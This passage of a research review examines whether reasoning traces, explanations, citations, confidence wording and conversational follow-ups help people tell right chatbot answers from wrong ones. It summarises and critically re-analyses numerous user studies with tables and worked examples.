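| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |

The gap in the first row is negative because the questions had surprising answers, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

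Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, which lifted overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%. But the researchers did not find a significant difference between the two increases, so the explanations may have made every answer more believable. Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% with no explanation or sources to 28% with an explanation.

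Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chatbots provide.

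Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Differences between the questions could account for some of this gap, since only three explanations were contradictory.

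### Traces, summaries and arguments for both sides

Kim's explanations were single paragraphs about trivia. Palod and colleagues tested longer reasoning on problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, expecting that they could follow the explanations but not solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

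The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with a different addition: R1's raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | False trust (%) |
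|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| Explanation in favour | 66.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

The paper also reports recall, which is another name for the share of right answers accepted, and these figures differ slightly from those above: 60.9% for the answer alone, 76.0% with the trace, 64.6% with the summary, 75.0% with the explanation in favour and 67.7% with both sides. Because half of the answers were wrong, recall and accuracy determine the share of wrong answers accepted:

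wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary, 58% with the explanation in favour and 47% with both sides. The two sets of figures lead to the same conclusions.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two grew from 6 points to 21, as much as it did with arguments for and against. These results do not support the researchers' description of traces as "persuasive but not informative". They also apply that description to one-sided explanations, which it fits better, since people who read them accepted more wrong answers than any other group, though the gap still grew to 16 points. By the researchers' own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, yet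 the paper's introduction states that traces and one-sided explanations increased it compared with showing none.

People judged answers as accurately with arguments for both sides as with the trace, but they differed in which answers they accepted. Compared with no explanation, arguments for both sides led people to accept right answers more often, by about 7 percentage points, and wrong ones less often, also by about 7. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as with no explanation, so the counterarguments did not simply make them more sceptical. This format would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with medical advice.

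These differences are uncertain, however. Each rate for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points even if the judgements were independent. People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided arguments, but the drop is no larger than that standard error and could easily be chance. They accepted more right answers with the trace, and that rise is about twice its standard error.

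Two-sided arguments can also lack substance. For a calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, the case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would lead to a different option. It gave no evidence that R1 had made any of them. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the warning applies.

Before each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with both sides and 58.9% with the trace. When they thought they knew the solution, their accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone, 61.5% with both sides and 63.6% with the trace. The second group had few cases, but the figures suggest that reasoning can distract people who can judge an answer themselves.

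People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanation after R1 had answered, and could only guess at R1's process. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that people had trouble understanding R1's traces. Groups of 25 people rated how well they understood the reasoning. Raw traces averaged 3.46, while summaries and two other kinds of text averaged 4.27 to 4.56.

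A confusing trace can be a useful warning. When Palod's participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time. Rewriting traces to be clearer might remove this warning without improving the answers.

### Which flaws do readers notice?

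The kind of error also affects whether readers catch it. Park and colleagues showed 800 people one moral scenario each, a picture with a short text, along with a model's verdict and reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

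Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts, so some of their reports of missing steps were probably right by chance. Missing steps are also the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined from six models that can interpret images. Using another model as a checker only partly helps, because the same six models detected just 30% to 68% of the planted omissions.

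Confident wording made readers less critical. They reported errors in 47% of the texts with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with phrases such as "without doubt", while their trust stayed the same. Part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms, since these figures include texts without errors, but the effect was largest for missing steps.

People who missed a flaw rated their agreement and trust almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed one trusted the system much less (1.99 out of 7, compared with 3.12). The difference does not prove that noticing the flaw lowered their trust, because someone who already disagrees with a verdict may read the reasoning more critically.

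Park's participants caught most contradictions, but most of Kim's participants accepted answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. The tasks differed in many ways. For example, Park and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning contained an error, while Kim's participants only had to answer a question, as chatbot users normally do. Experiments that ask people to look for errors may therefore overestimate how often people notice them in everyday use.

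### Does a clearer layout help?

If readers miss errors because reasoning is long and disorganised, a better layout should help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about the same arithmetic, logic and factual problems. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the texts. Fifty people tried to find the errors, and reporting an error in a correct text counted as a false alarm.

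| Format | Preferred overall (%) | False alarms (%) | Errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| One of five attempts, with the level of agreement | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 |
| Plan, then solution | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| General template applied to the problem | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

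Readers of plain step-by-step text found the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms, but more people preferred the format with a plan. Lim and colleagues conclude that people don't prefer the formats that help them check an answer.

The preference is slight, at 13 people (26%) against 11 (22%) out of 50. The error figures also come from few judgements, because each participant saw each format only once in this task, sometimes with an error and sometimes without. The two rates for each format are therefore based on at most 50 readings combined. The difference in false alarms between plain text and the plan could come from about three people.

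In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the series of smaller questions and the template, because these formats allowed a clean change. The figures for locating errors in the other four formats therefore come only from arithmetic and logic problems. The template's low score may partly reflect harder material, although the series of smaller questions scored 90.5% with the same mix of problems. Readers also chose that series most often as the best format for critical evaluation. The results partly support their choice, since the series came second for locating real errors, although it also had the most false alarms.

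*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a layout designed for checking solutions to mathematics problems. It splits each solution into steps that state a goal, the facts used and the result. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on, and users can correct a step and have the model redo the rest. In an experiment with 80 people, 37 used this layout and 43 read ordinary step-by-step text. Each person judged four solutions, two of which were wrong.

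Participants rated the structured layout as significantly easier to use and more useful than ordinary text. With it, they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary text. Feedback from participants who had spotted at least one error led the model to a right answer 36% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary text. Neither difference was significant, but both favoured ordinary text. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, because the structured solutions were about three times as long. The problems were only at primary-school level, so accuracy of 62% to 68% suggests that many people read the solutions without redoing the sums.

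### Tests where reasoning helped, and where it did not

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest benefit in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose six questions that the model got right and four that it got wrong. Twenty students saw only the model's answers, and another 20 also saw its explanations.

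| | Answer alone (%) | With the model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 62.5 | 89.2 |
| Wrong answers replaced with the right one | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5 | 72.5 |

Students who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the model, which scored 60%. A third group, which read explanations written by human experts, reached only 55.5%. Even the students who read the model's explanations left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected.

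The result needs to be replicated because it depends on four wrong answers and 20 students in each group. The paper gives the same test statistic for correcting errors as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so it is unclear how statistically significant the improvement in correcting errors was. The difference in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously.

The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the image regions that mattered to the model. They could change their answer at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, though the explanation did raise their confidence. In a second study with 100 students,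 those who read written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences were not significant.

Seeing the reasoning also did not help people who were already good at the task. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is small, and the justification gave these students little they could not work out themselves.

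### Why the results differ

The table compares people's accuracy with and without seeing the reasoning in the experiments that tested both. The figures for Kim and colleagues are calculated from their acceptance rates.

| Study | Task | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Surprising facts, no sources | 44.5 | 47.7 |
| Palod and colleagues | Exam problems, raw trace | 53.8 | 60.4 |
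| Cohen and colleagues | Verbal logic | 48.5 | 72.5 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Visual puzzles | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 83.6 | 80.9 |

Much of the variation probably depends on whether readers could check the reasoning against something in front of them. A logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text. Kim's participants could not do this when they had no sources. Rereading an explanation that gives a false percentage for the water in human skin will not reveal the error. In the visual puzzles, people had to translate sentences about shapes back into pictures, which takes effort and makes mistakes easy to miss. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar account, but their experiments also differed in the models and explanations used, so they cannot isolate the cause.

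If a railway chatbot explains that a train arrives at 9:50 and the connection leaves at 9:45, the traveller can see that the journey it recommends is impossible. If it misstates the arrival time as 9:40, the reasoning looks sound, and she needs the timetable to catch the error.

How much the reasoning helps also depends on how hard the task is for the reader. People who can solve the problem have little to gain from seeing the reasoning, as with Zhu's undergraduates and Palod's participants who already knew the solution. People who understand none of the reasoning can only judge whether it sounds convincing. Reasoning should help most when people can follow a solution they could not produce themselves. The LSAT students fit this description, since they did poorly with the answer alone and much better with an explanation.

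The model that writes the reasoning also makes a difference. To compare models, Zhu and colleagues had other language models judge each model's answers with and without justifications. They sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judge was correct without the justification. A model's score is the share of correct judgements made with the justification, averaged across the four groups. A judge that accepts every answer therefore gives a score of 50%, however accurate the model is.

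More accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Training a model to give answers people prefer had a similar effect. With one small model, judges given the justifications caught 72% of the wrong mathematics answers they had missed without them, but only 60% after this training. Adding new information helped, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or an outside fact-check, but rewording the justifications did not. The judges in these tests were programs whose verdicts agreed only moderately with the students', so people may respond differently.

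Finally, the value of an explanation depends on how often the chatbot errs. Half of the answers in Kim's experiment were wrong, far more than users of a good chatbot would meet. Suppose instead that nine in ten were right and people accepted them at the same rates as before. Their overall accuracy would be:

| Shown with the answer | Half of the answers right (%) | Nine in ten right (%) |
|---|---|---|
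| Nothing | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Sources alone give the best result when half of the answers are wrong. With the more accurate chatbot, explanations look better because they persuade people to accept answers that are usually right. Out of 1,000 questions, an explanation would lead people to accept 99 more right answers and about five more wrong ones. Showing it would still do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 20 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be for a question about the dose of a medicine.

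These calculations assume that people would treat a better chatbot's answers the same way. But people may well become less alert when errors are rare, and if Zhu and colleagues are right about stronger models, the remaining errors will also be harder to spot.

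## Do sources, confidence statements and stated limits help people check an answer?

When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues added links to a chatbot's answers, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Links, confidence statements and stated limits help users decide whether and how to check an answer. Unlike a reasoning trace or an attribution score, they don't describe how the model computed the answer.

The railway chatbot could link its refusal to the current page of bicycle rules, add that it is 70% sure, and warn that it has no information about engineering works. The traveller could read the rule, decide whether 70% is good enough for a journey that matters, and look up the engineering works herself. She still wouldn't know why the chatbot ruled out the 8:15. ContextCite looks for sources the model used, but a displayed link can be useful even if the model never used the page. The link doesn't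 help if the page doesn't support the answer or if she never opens it.

### Deliberately faulty explanations

In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), Łajewska, Spina and colleagues tested sources, confidence scores and stated limits with 160 crowd workers. They picked ten questions that are hard for search systems, either because the available documents cover the topic poorly or because the topic is complex or controversial. One was about how the United States had reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. For each question, one of the researchers wrote a good answer and a flawed one that contained a factual error, was one-sided or covered only part of the issue. The researchers also made some of the explanations faulty.

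| Explanation | Accurate version | Faulty version | Did the fault significantly affect ratings of the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The passage behind the answer, with key words highlighted and a link | A passage on the same topic that did not support the answer | No |
| Confidence | High for a good answer, low for a flawed one | The reverse | Yes |
| Limitations | A warning that fitted the answer's flaw | An irrelevant warning, for example about an outdated source when the real problem was controversy | No |

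The study had ten conditions, with 16 people in each. Eight combined good or flawed answers, accurate or faulty explanations, and text or graphics. The other two showed good or flawed answers without explanations. In the graphic versions, confidence appeared as bars like those for a phone signal, and limitations appeared as a warning label. Each person rated ten answers on a four-point scale for qualities such as usefulness, correctness and fairness.

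Łajewska and colleagues conclude that people notice when a system's stated confidence does not match their own confidence in the answer. The evidence is indirect, because the questionnaire measured how aware people were of the assistant's confidence, not whether they thought the scores were wrong. Each person also saw either ten good answers or ten flawed ones, so the scores they saw were all high or all low. The experiment therefore did not test whether confidence scores help people pick out flawed answers among good ones, as chatbot users need to do.

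People had trouble judging the answers themselves. The quality of an answer significantly affected how they rated its correctness, but not how they rated its completeness, factuality or fairness, even though the researchers had planted flaws of these kinds.

Faulty explanations lowered the perceived usefulness of the answers. But people gave both good and flawed answers the highest usefulness ratings when there were no explanations. The researchers suggest that the explanations cluttered the answer or made people more critical. Being more critical would help with flawed answers, but people also rated good answers lower when they came with explanations. Presenting the explanations as text or graphics made no clear difference to usefulness, although people rated warnings slightly higher as text. One participant wanted a percentage instead of the "wifi connection symbol".

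In their comments, 18 people said the warnings and confidence scores helped them understand the limits of the system and its answers. People who had seen faulty explanations also made positive comments. Nobody mentioned that some sources did not support the answers.

### When the explanations are always true

In their later study, *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog used only truthful explanations. Participants saw pairs of answers, one better than the other, and chose between them twice, first without explanations and then with them. For each type of explanation, the researchers collected ten judgements on each of ten questions, so each figure in the last column is out of 100.

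| Type | Shown with the better answer | Shown with the worse answer | Switched from worse to better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | A list of supporting passages | A notice that the answer has no traceable origin | 23 |
| Factual grounding | Links from each statement to a supporting passage | A notice that nobody can reliably check the claims against sources | 27 |
| Information coverage | A notice that the answer covers several aspects | A notice that it covers one aspect, with keywords for what is missing | 19 |

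People trusted the better answer more in 84 of the 300 comparisons when they saw no explanations, and in 165 when they saw them. According to the paper's introduction, source attribution was the most effective type, but more people switched after seeing the grounding links. The differences between the three types are small enough to be due to chance.

The overall improvement is large, but participants could almost tell from the notices alone which answer to choose. A notice that an answer has no traceable origin is a judgment of its quality, and a commercial chatbot would have to detect that problem before it could display the notice. There was no comparison group that chose twice without seeing explanations, so some people may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Only 21 people took part, and the six who completed every set of questions supplied 180 of the 300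 comparisons.

Even with such direct help, people did not choose the better answer in 135 cases. Some preferred answers that named practical resources or gave specific examples, whether or not the examples were factual. Others said sources did not matter for a subjective question, such as which Marvel film is best.

The two experiments suggest that people follow these explanations when they are true but often fail to notice when they are false, so the quality of a chatbot's citations matters a great deal.

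### Citations that support nothing

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions about public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. The researchers kept the text the same and varied what appeared with it. Some participants saw links, either valid ones or ones that were broken, invalid or made up. Participants then rated the answers for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

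Links significantly increased trust in the answer and willingness to share it with a friend, and invalid links had as much effect as valid ones. The increase in trust was significant for three of the nine questions, those on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI. Another group read Google's general description of how its AI search works, which mentions that it uses high-quality web results. The description had no effect on average, though it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI.

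In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each put ten questions of their own choice to a website that used GPT-4, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were search results that fitted the answer. For others, the website picked them at random from the search results for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax.

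People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Li and Aral found no difference in trust between valid and invalid links. The findings may differ because a random address looks wrong when someone reads it, while an invented one can look suitable.

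The citations in Ding's experiment were bare numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Those who looked gave lower ratings, perhaps because what they saw put them off, or because they had looked only when an answer already seemed doubtful. Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not significant. Random citations therefore seem to stop raising trust once someone checks them.

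### How often people open a source

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) is a small study that observed 12 undergraduates using nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The students had to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, so they had more reason to open the sources than most users do. Even so, the rates of hovering and clicking stayed below 25% for every chatbot. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for chatbots with poor references.

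The evidence closest to everyday use comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview.

| Study | Situation | Action | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging ChatGPT's answers | Hovered over a reference | About 22% |
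| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging ChatGPT's answers | Clicked on a reference | About 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | People rating answers to their own questions | Hovered over a citation | About 10% of answers with citations |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |

People who saw an AI Overview were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and more likely to end their browsing session (26%, compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for search wording and differences between users, but they do not prove that the overviews caused the behaviour, because Google may show overviews for questions that a short answer can settle. Chapekis and colleagues also counted only the first three sources in each overview,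 and they collected the result pages ten or eleven days after the month ended, by which time some may have changed.

Many answers are trivial or familiar, so people don't need to check them all. But a low rate of checking is a problem when people check wrong answers no more often than right ones. Suppose the railway chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and passengers open the source for a random 10%. They will check about 20 of the wrong answers and leave the other 180 unchecked, and the links may make those answers more believable. A confidence statement could help passengers choose which answers to check, so that they catch more errors with the same effort.

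### What a confidence score has to do

A confidence score can be accurate on average and still not help people tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is how well the scores match the average rate of error, from discrimination, which is how well they separate wrong answers from right ones.

If the railway chatbot is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the passengers learn nothing about where to look. Suppose instead that it attaches "95% sure" to half of the 1,000 answers and "65% sure" to the other half, and both figures are accurate:

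| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 475 | 25 |
| 65% | 325 | 175 |

The average is still 80%, but passengers who check only the 65% answers will now look at 175 of the 200 wrong ones.

Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 when every answer gets "80% sure" and about 0.73 in the table. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, good calibration often goes with poor discrimination in practice.

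### From the model's confidence to the user's

A model's probabilities may be informative without users learning them, because users see only its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information is lost in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). For multiple-choice questions, they read the probability that the model gave each option. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

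Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, without any numerical confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, and a person who reads the explanation estimates 0.95. The calibration gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and the user's confidence match the true accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones.

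In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models normally write, and they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the second, 179 people read explanations that opened with wording of low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when an answer the model was unsure of opened with low-confidence wording.

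This is good evidence that users can take in uncertainty from plain words. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Hedges are less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones when a chatbot is nearly always right or its few errors come with high confidence. The models are also old; the newest is a version of GPT-4o.

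In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine driven by a language model. When the search engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less confident in it and less inclined to agree with it. They also relied less on its wrong answers, and their own answers were more accurate.

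The exact wording makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

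All the percentages are multiples of four, so each may come from about 25 judgements, and small differences between phrases mean little. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still large. People relied on 68% of the answers with no statement of confidence, and on almost none of those that began with "not sure".

People who react this strongly to a hedge also lose correct answers. If the railway chatbot put "I'm not sure" before its 500 less certain answers and passengers rejected them all, they would avoid 175 wrong answers but lose 325 right ones. If they checked the timetable instead, they would lose only some time. It therefore matters whether a hedge leads people to check an answer or reject it.

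In Li and Aral's experiment, one group saw AI answers in which orange marked low-confidence text and, in some cases, green marked high-confidence text. The colours lowered trust and willingness to share, though less when green appeared alongside orange. This group also clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw the plain AI answer, while people who saw links clicked more and spent more time. The colours evidently did not prompt more investigation, but Li and Aral did not measure whether anyone's judgement improved.

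### What people do in real conversations

In experiments, researchers give people a question and ask for a judgement. To see what happens without such a request, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. The exchanges came from one collection of conversations that users had shared publicly and another of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to donate.

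Biswas and Lin included exchanges in which the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. They classed the user's message as "checking" if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), "challenging" if it disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user simply carried on.

| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying exchanges | 368,644 | 75.3% of all exchanges |
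| Chatbot invokes research, experts or another authority | 117,715 | 31.9% of qualifying exchanges |
| Chatbot's reply contains a web address | 4,889 | 1.33% of qualifying exchanges |
| User checks or challenges | About 105,800 | 28.7% of qualifying exchanges |

Chatbots in these records appealed to authority about 24 times as often as they gave a web address, according to a program that found the appeals by matching phrases. When a person reviewed about 20 of the program's matches, 67% were correct. If that rate holds generally, the program correctly found appeals to authority in about 21% of qualifying replies, still 16 times the share that gave a web address.

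The 1.33% figure misses some of the sources users saw, because the records keep the text of a conversation but often omit the panels and buttons in which chatbots display their links. Only 0.5% of the recorded replies from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, contain a web address. By contrast, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and found citations in 91.2% of the 2,848 responses, with an average of nine in each response that had any. Ordinary chats also include many requests for which a chatbot never searches the web, so the true share for them is probably between 1.33% and 91.2%.

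The 28.7% is a share of qualifying exchanges only, and amounts to about 22% of all exchanges. It isn't directly comparable with the 1% of visits to AI Overviews that led to a click on a source, because it counts messages such as "Are you sure?" as checking. Those messages go back to the program that made the claim, and the tests by Lachenmaier and colleagues showed that the program may then repeat a wrong answer or withdraw a right one.

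A language model assigned the labels. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels they examined, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

### Which replies people question

Biswas and Lin then compared replies with and without particular features, accounting for the topic, the length of the reply and the model. When a reply expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the checking ratio was 8% higher and the challenging ratio was 14% lower. Users in these conversations seem to treat a hedge as a reason to ask more questions rather than to object. This is more encouraging than the result for coloured highlighting, but the effect is small.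 Biswas and Lin also didn't assign the hedges at random, so chatbots may hedge most on problems that would have prompted questions anyway.

In a less detailed comparison, the ratio of users checking a reply to accepting it was 73% higher when the reply contained a web address, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 86% higher. The same caution applies here, since the links may have encouraged scrutiny, or chatbots may give links mainly on disputed subjects.

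Users checked and challenged replies much more in some conversations than in others. In a tenth of the conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged about 71% or more of the replies. Users who had just challenged one reply challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Most of this difference remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation, so it comes mainly from some conversations being contentious throughout, and much less from one challenge leading to another.

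### What the records leave out

The records don't include clicks on sources or visits to other websites. If the traveller opens the railway's timetable, finds that the chatbot was right and types "And the return journey?", her message counts as accepting, just as it would if she had believed the chatbot without looking. If she finds an error and types a correction, her message counts as challenging, although she may have checked more carefully than in either of the other cases.

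The analysis also excludes any reply that the user did not answer, such as the last one in a conversation. That reply may have satisfied the user or led her to give up and look elsewhere.

No one established which of the chatbots' replies were correct, either. A challenge may correct an error or introduce one, so the 28.7% figure doesn't measure how often users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. To measure that, researchers would need conversations with known right answers and a record of which sources users opened before replying.

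## Is it better to let people question an explanation?

Most of the explanations tested so far were fixed texts that users couldn't ask questions about. People rarely explain things to each other this way. If the traveller asked a station clerk why she couldn't take the 8:15, the clerk would give a short answer, and the traveller could then ask about anything still unclear.

### Why one explanation may not be enough

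*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of social science research, treats explanation as part of a conversation. People usually give only a few of an event's causes, which they select based on what they think the listener already believes.

A why-question also tends to contain an unspoken comparison. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?" The traveller may want to know why she can take the 9:40 but not the 8:15, or why a friend could take the 8:15 yesterday and she can't. "The rush hour ends at nine" answers the first question, and "your friend had no bicycle" answers the second. If the explanation is fixed, its designer has to guess which comparison she means. Knowing the comparison makes explaining easier, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

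Experts are poor judges of what other people know. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) point out in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* that assuming too much knowledge harms communication as much as assuming too little.

Professionals who use explanations have similar complaints. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers, all of whom had used tools such as LIME. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and the same number disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Conversation addresses the first complaint but not the second, because the answer to a follow-up question can also be wrong. The interviewees were also describing a system they wanted, not one they had tried.

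### How these systems work

Most of the systems researchers have tested use a chat window to explain a separate classifier, such as a model that approves loans. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about chatbots that explain themselves. They show what people gain from asking questions, but not whether a chatbot can report the causes of its own replies.

The usual design has four steps. Suppose a bank's model has rejected a loan application, and the customer asks, "What if I borrowed less?"

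1. The program interprets the question. It recognises a what-if question about the size of the loan.
2. It chooses an explanation method that suits this type of question.
3. It runs the method, in this case by lowering the amount in the application and running the loan model again.
4. It puts the result into words.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built a loan assistant with five methods:

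| Customer's question | What the program does |
|---|---|
| How does income affect decisions in general? | Varies income and plots the model's predictions |
| Which details mattered most in my case? | Computes Shapley values for the details in the application |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Searches for a similar application with the opposite result |
| What if I borrowed less? | Edits the application and runs the model again |
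| Which steps led to the decision? | Displays a path through a decision tree |

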